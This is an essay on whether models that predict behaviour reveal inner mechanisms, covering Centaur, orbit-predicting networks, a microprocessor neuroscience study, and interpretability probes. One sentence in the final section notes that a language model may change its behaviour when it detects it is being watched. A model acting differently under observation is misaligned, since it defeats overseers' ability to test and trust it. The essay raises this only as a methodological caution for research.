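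Knowledge of the gears also helps in situations missing from the records. If the box has a switch that disconnects the gears and nobody has ever used it, someone who has seen the inside can predict what it does, but the trained model can't. Wentworth also expects people who know the gears to cope with a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand could. That is less certain, because the teeth may break at high speed, and predicting that requires knowing what they are made of.

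Outside behaviour can rule out some accounts of the inside. Suppose a crank drives a wheel through a mechanism hidden in a box. If the wheel's speed depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably doesn't contain a flywheel, because a flywheel would make the speed depend on the crank's earlier movements too. Background knowledge can narrow the possibilities further. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later inferred from the results, and from a guess about how the maker had cut the dice, that one die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces than in the other two directions. Anyone who found that die could measure it to check his conclusion.

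### Centaur

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of behaviour, such as choosing between gambles or learning from rewards. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict all of these behaviours with one model, Centaur. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only some added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

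Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had kept out of the training data. They scored each model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and the psychologists' specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. In a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42, although none of its training experiments had exactly three. The specialised model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that guessing would give.

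This is strong evidence that Centaur predicts behaviour in experiments like these. Binz and colleagues also describe a model of this kind as an important step towards a unified theory of the mind, and most of the criticism is about that claim. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to such a theory, "at least not out of the box".

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Nothing in Centaur stands for a memory or a goal, so nobody can check whether the mind contains the same parts. They also point out that a theory of memory rules out some results. No serious theory, for example, allows events to become easier to remember as time passes. They expect that Centaur could reproduce such results too. Researchers could test this by training a copy on invented data in which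 memory improves with time. If the copy fitted these data as well as Centaur fits data from real people, Centaur's success with real people would be little evidence of how human memory works.

Brain scans come closest to providing evidence about internal workings. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people playing a two-stage game better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation was only 0.007 and barely significant. Orr and colleagues object that a separate regression for each person and brain region links the model to the brain. Both the brain and the model must also carry information about the task, so we should expect some correlation even if they work quite differently. This is a good objection, and it has some experimental support. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and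 colleagues, 2026) reports that models without Centaur's special training can match brain activity about as well.

The difference between Centaur and people is clearer when the experiments are changed. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, according to a Science news story that Kritik Bakis (2025) reposted. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. Both results follow from how Centaur works, because the digits remain in the text it processes and it gives a reaction time by writing a number. A much simpler model with a limited memory would have correctly predicted that people can't recall long lists, without any data on such lists. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that behaved like people in these tests might not give any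 insight into why people behave that way.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur's success has a simpler explanation. They took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when the text contained only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

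Their results suggest that such patterns explain part of Centaur's success, but the instruction to answer J is a poor test of understanding. Centaur was supposed to predict what people had done, and the text showed them giving other answers. A forecaster who understood the instruction would also have seen that nobody was following it. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about the study by the time it published.

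Another rival account is that a model can fit people's choices without special training on them. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of how the two-stage game works, and some of them fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. That was one task out of 160, so it doesn't show that the training was pointless, but it does weaken any argument that Centaur resembles the mind because it fits people's choices on that task.

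### Using Centaur to find an explanation

Centaur has been more useful for finding explanations than as an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated good or bad. The experts' reliability ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

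Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a formal model and scored it by its AIC, which is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability the model gives to the data. A lower score is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices contained a good deal of regularity that the rule had missed. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these, people had picked a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers blended the two parts of the rule instead of applying them in turn, the score fell to 71.7. The new model fitted as well as Centaur, and people could read it. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*.

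Someone who weighs up all the ratings can make very similar choices to those the blended rule predicts, so the rule may not explain how people chose. Binz and colleagues take it as a sign that people combine two simple rules instead of weighing up all the ratings. Giving the four experts weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from most to least reliable, has the same effect as following the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other. Giving each expert a weight of 1 is the same as counting good ratings. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. Product A has fewer good ratings, but its weighted total is 5.5 and B's is 5, so someone who only added up weighted ratings would choose A, as a participant did.

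The researchers did test a strategy of adding weighted ratings, and it fitted worse, but its fit depends on the weights. Recording which ratings people look at, and in what order, would give better evidence, because someone who follows the best expert can often stop after one or two ratings, while someone who adds them all up has to look at every one. Orr and colleagues complain that the Centaur study left out such evidence, for example eye tracking.

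### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Checking whether a model has found the right explanation is easier with planets than with people, because the right explanation for how planets move is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues trained a neural network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

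They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is F = G m₁m₂/r², by training it a little further on a small sample of the true forces. If the network already worked with masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly, but its predictions were badly wrong. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found meaningless expressions, which differed between samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple forecaster that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

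A forecaster can extend a planet's orbit without knowing about forces. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can continue it. But extending the ellipse and applying Newton's laws give different predictions if something disturbs the system. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a sun of mass M moves at a speed v given by v² = GM/r, and it needs v² = 2GM/r to escape. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the escape speed would fall to the speed the planet already had, so the planet would leave and never return. A forecaster who only extended the ellipse would predict that it keeps orbiting.

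The study is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law to make its predictions, but it doesn't show what the network used instead. The test is also indirect, since the extra training might have failed to reveal something the network had learned. Part of the law may also have been impossible to learn, because a light planet's own mass hardly affects its path, even though the force on the planet is proportional to that mass.

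### A microprocessor as a test for neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, to test whether the methods would lead to the right explanation. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the equivalent of an animal's behaviour.

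Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what happens when it is damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose one part of an adding machine handles carrying, and one game only adds 2 and 3 while another adds 7 and 8. Removing that part will stop only the second game, even though carrying is not specific to that game.

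Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was closely related to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though their function was not directly related to brightness. Other standard analyses revealed patterns much like those in brains, but none led to an engineer's explanation, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and small memories, and these carry out a program one instruction at a time. An engineer can use this explanation to predict how the chip will run a game that nobody has written yet.

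The damage experiments were real interventions, and they correctly showed what each removal would do to each game. They failed as explanations because Jonas and Kording had described the behaviour in the wrong terms. Looking for parts that Donkey Kong depends on can't reveal an adder. More recordings wouldn't have helped, since they could already record every transistor.

A defender of neuroscience can reply that a better experimenter would have run tiny programs instead of whole games, and compared one that adds with one that doesn't. Neuroscientists do design tasks like this, and it might well have worked, though it helps to know beforehand that a processor adds. Brains may be easier to study than chips in some respects, for instance if damage to a region affects related abilities, but they may also be harder because nobody designed them to be taken apart. The study shows that these analyses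 can produce plausible findings about a system without leading to an explanation of it, though it doesn't show that neuroscience fails on brains. Neuroscientists therefore need some other reason to trust the analyses.

### Looking inside AI models

Like Jonas and Kording, researchers who study neural networks can record and change every value inside the system they study. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use this access to try to work out which parts of a trained network do what. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study networks much as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into working parts and testing the results with experiments.

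Their main reason is safety, since nobody can test a network on every possible input. They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It mistook an apple for a phone when the apple had a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary testing would not have led people to expect this. But CLIP has units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and someone who knew about them could have predicted the mistake. Once somebody thinks of labeling an apple, though, the test takes a minute and doesn't require looking inside the model. The internal finding is valuable mainly because it helps people choose which of countless possible tests to try.

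Kästner and Crook's most detailed example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They found units that seemed to detect curves and checked this in several ways:

1. They generated the images that made each unit most active, and the images showed curves.
2. They checked that the units also responded to curves in ordinary photographs.
3. They considered a rival account, that the units detected a few particular curved objects. They tested it with artificial curves in different colours, some filled in, and the units responded to these too.
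4. They traced the connections back through the earlier layers. Units that detect edges feed into units for lines and rough curves, and these feed into the curve detectors.
5. They built a copy of this circuit by setting its connections by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

This is close to the best work of its kind. It describes a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. Olah and colleagues examined the original connections as well as the hand-built copy. The copy alone would not have been enough, because a different mechanism can produce the same behaviour, just as a three-gear box can copy a five-gear one. They explained how the network detects curves, which is a small part of how it recognises a dog.

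Most claims about what happens inside AI models have less support. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and on other kinds of input. It is predictive if people can use it to anticipate what the model will do in new cases.

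In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, and the model has chosen the masculine although the English gives no hint. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, and that in the training text all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron could then stand for doctors or for men, and only some sentences can settle which:

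| The sentence is about | If the neuron stands for doctors | If the neuron stands for men |
|---|---|---|
| A male doctor | Active | Active |
| A female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| A male baker | Inactive | Active |

Lee and colleagues mention that the neuron might also be active for "the doctor is the man". That sentence fits both readings, but the other two rows can distinguish them. If the neuron stands for doctors, the model is assigning gender by profession, and changing the neuron might remove the bias. If it stands for men, switching it off would spoil correct translations of sentences about men.

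Lee and colleagues describe a real case of this problem. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature connected with a model's refusals of requests in text laid out as a chat, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also rated four families of methods against their three standards, and none met all of them. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, and maps of which words a model attends to failed all three. These ratings are brief judgments in a position paper rather than measurements, but they agree with the poor results of such tools in forecasting tests.

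### Whether internal findings need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are sceptical of a more ambitious kind of claim, that a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. The usual evidence for beliefs comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity for sentences labelled true or false. If the probe can then sort new sentences into true and false, they infer that the model represents truth.

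This inference can go wrong. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an early probe, trained on positive statements, failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes handle negation better. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting what most people believe, since the two usually coincide. Researchers could check this with true statements that many people reject, such as "lightning can strike the same place twice".

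Friedman and Duede's main worry is that such checks don't rule out another explanation, that the model accepts a sentence without believing it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act on it consistently, without believing it. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. A belief should change with the evidence and stay the same if only the stakes change, while people may accept something in one setting and not in another. A probe trained only to separate true sentences from false ones can't show whether a model believes a sentence or merely accepts it.

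They conclude that researchers should start by studying how a model behaves across many settings, and they support this with an argument from neuroscience. Nobody would discover that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather alone. Biologists first saw birds flapping their wings and then worked out what feathers contribute. The microprocessor study supports this argument. Its methods failed partly because the researchers lacked a good description of what the chip was doing.

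But behaviour alone isn't enough either. Two models could answer alike in every setting anybody has tried and still work differently, as the two gearboxes do, and Friedman and Duede note that a model may change its behaviour if it detects that somebody is watching. Researchers would learn more by varying the setting and reading the model's internal activity at the same time. Suppose a probe indicates that a model treats "this bridge is safe" as true when the sentence comes up in a quiz. Researchers could then ask the model whether to send a loaded lorry across, without giving it new evidence about the bridge. If the model says no and the probe's reading changes too, mere acceptance becomes the more likely explanation. If it says no while the reading stays the same, it may believe that the bridge is probably safe but require more certainty before risking a driver's life.
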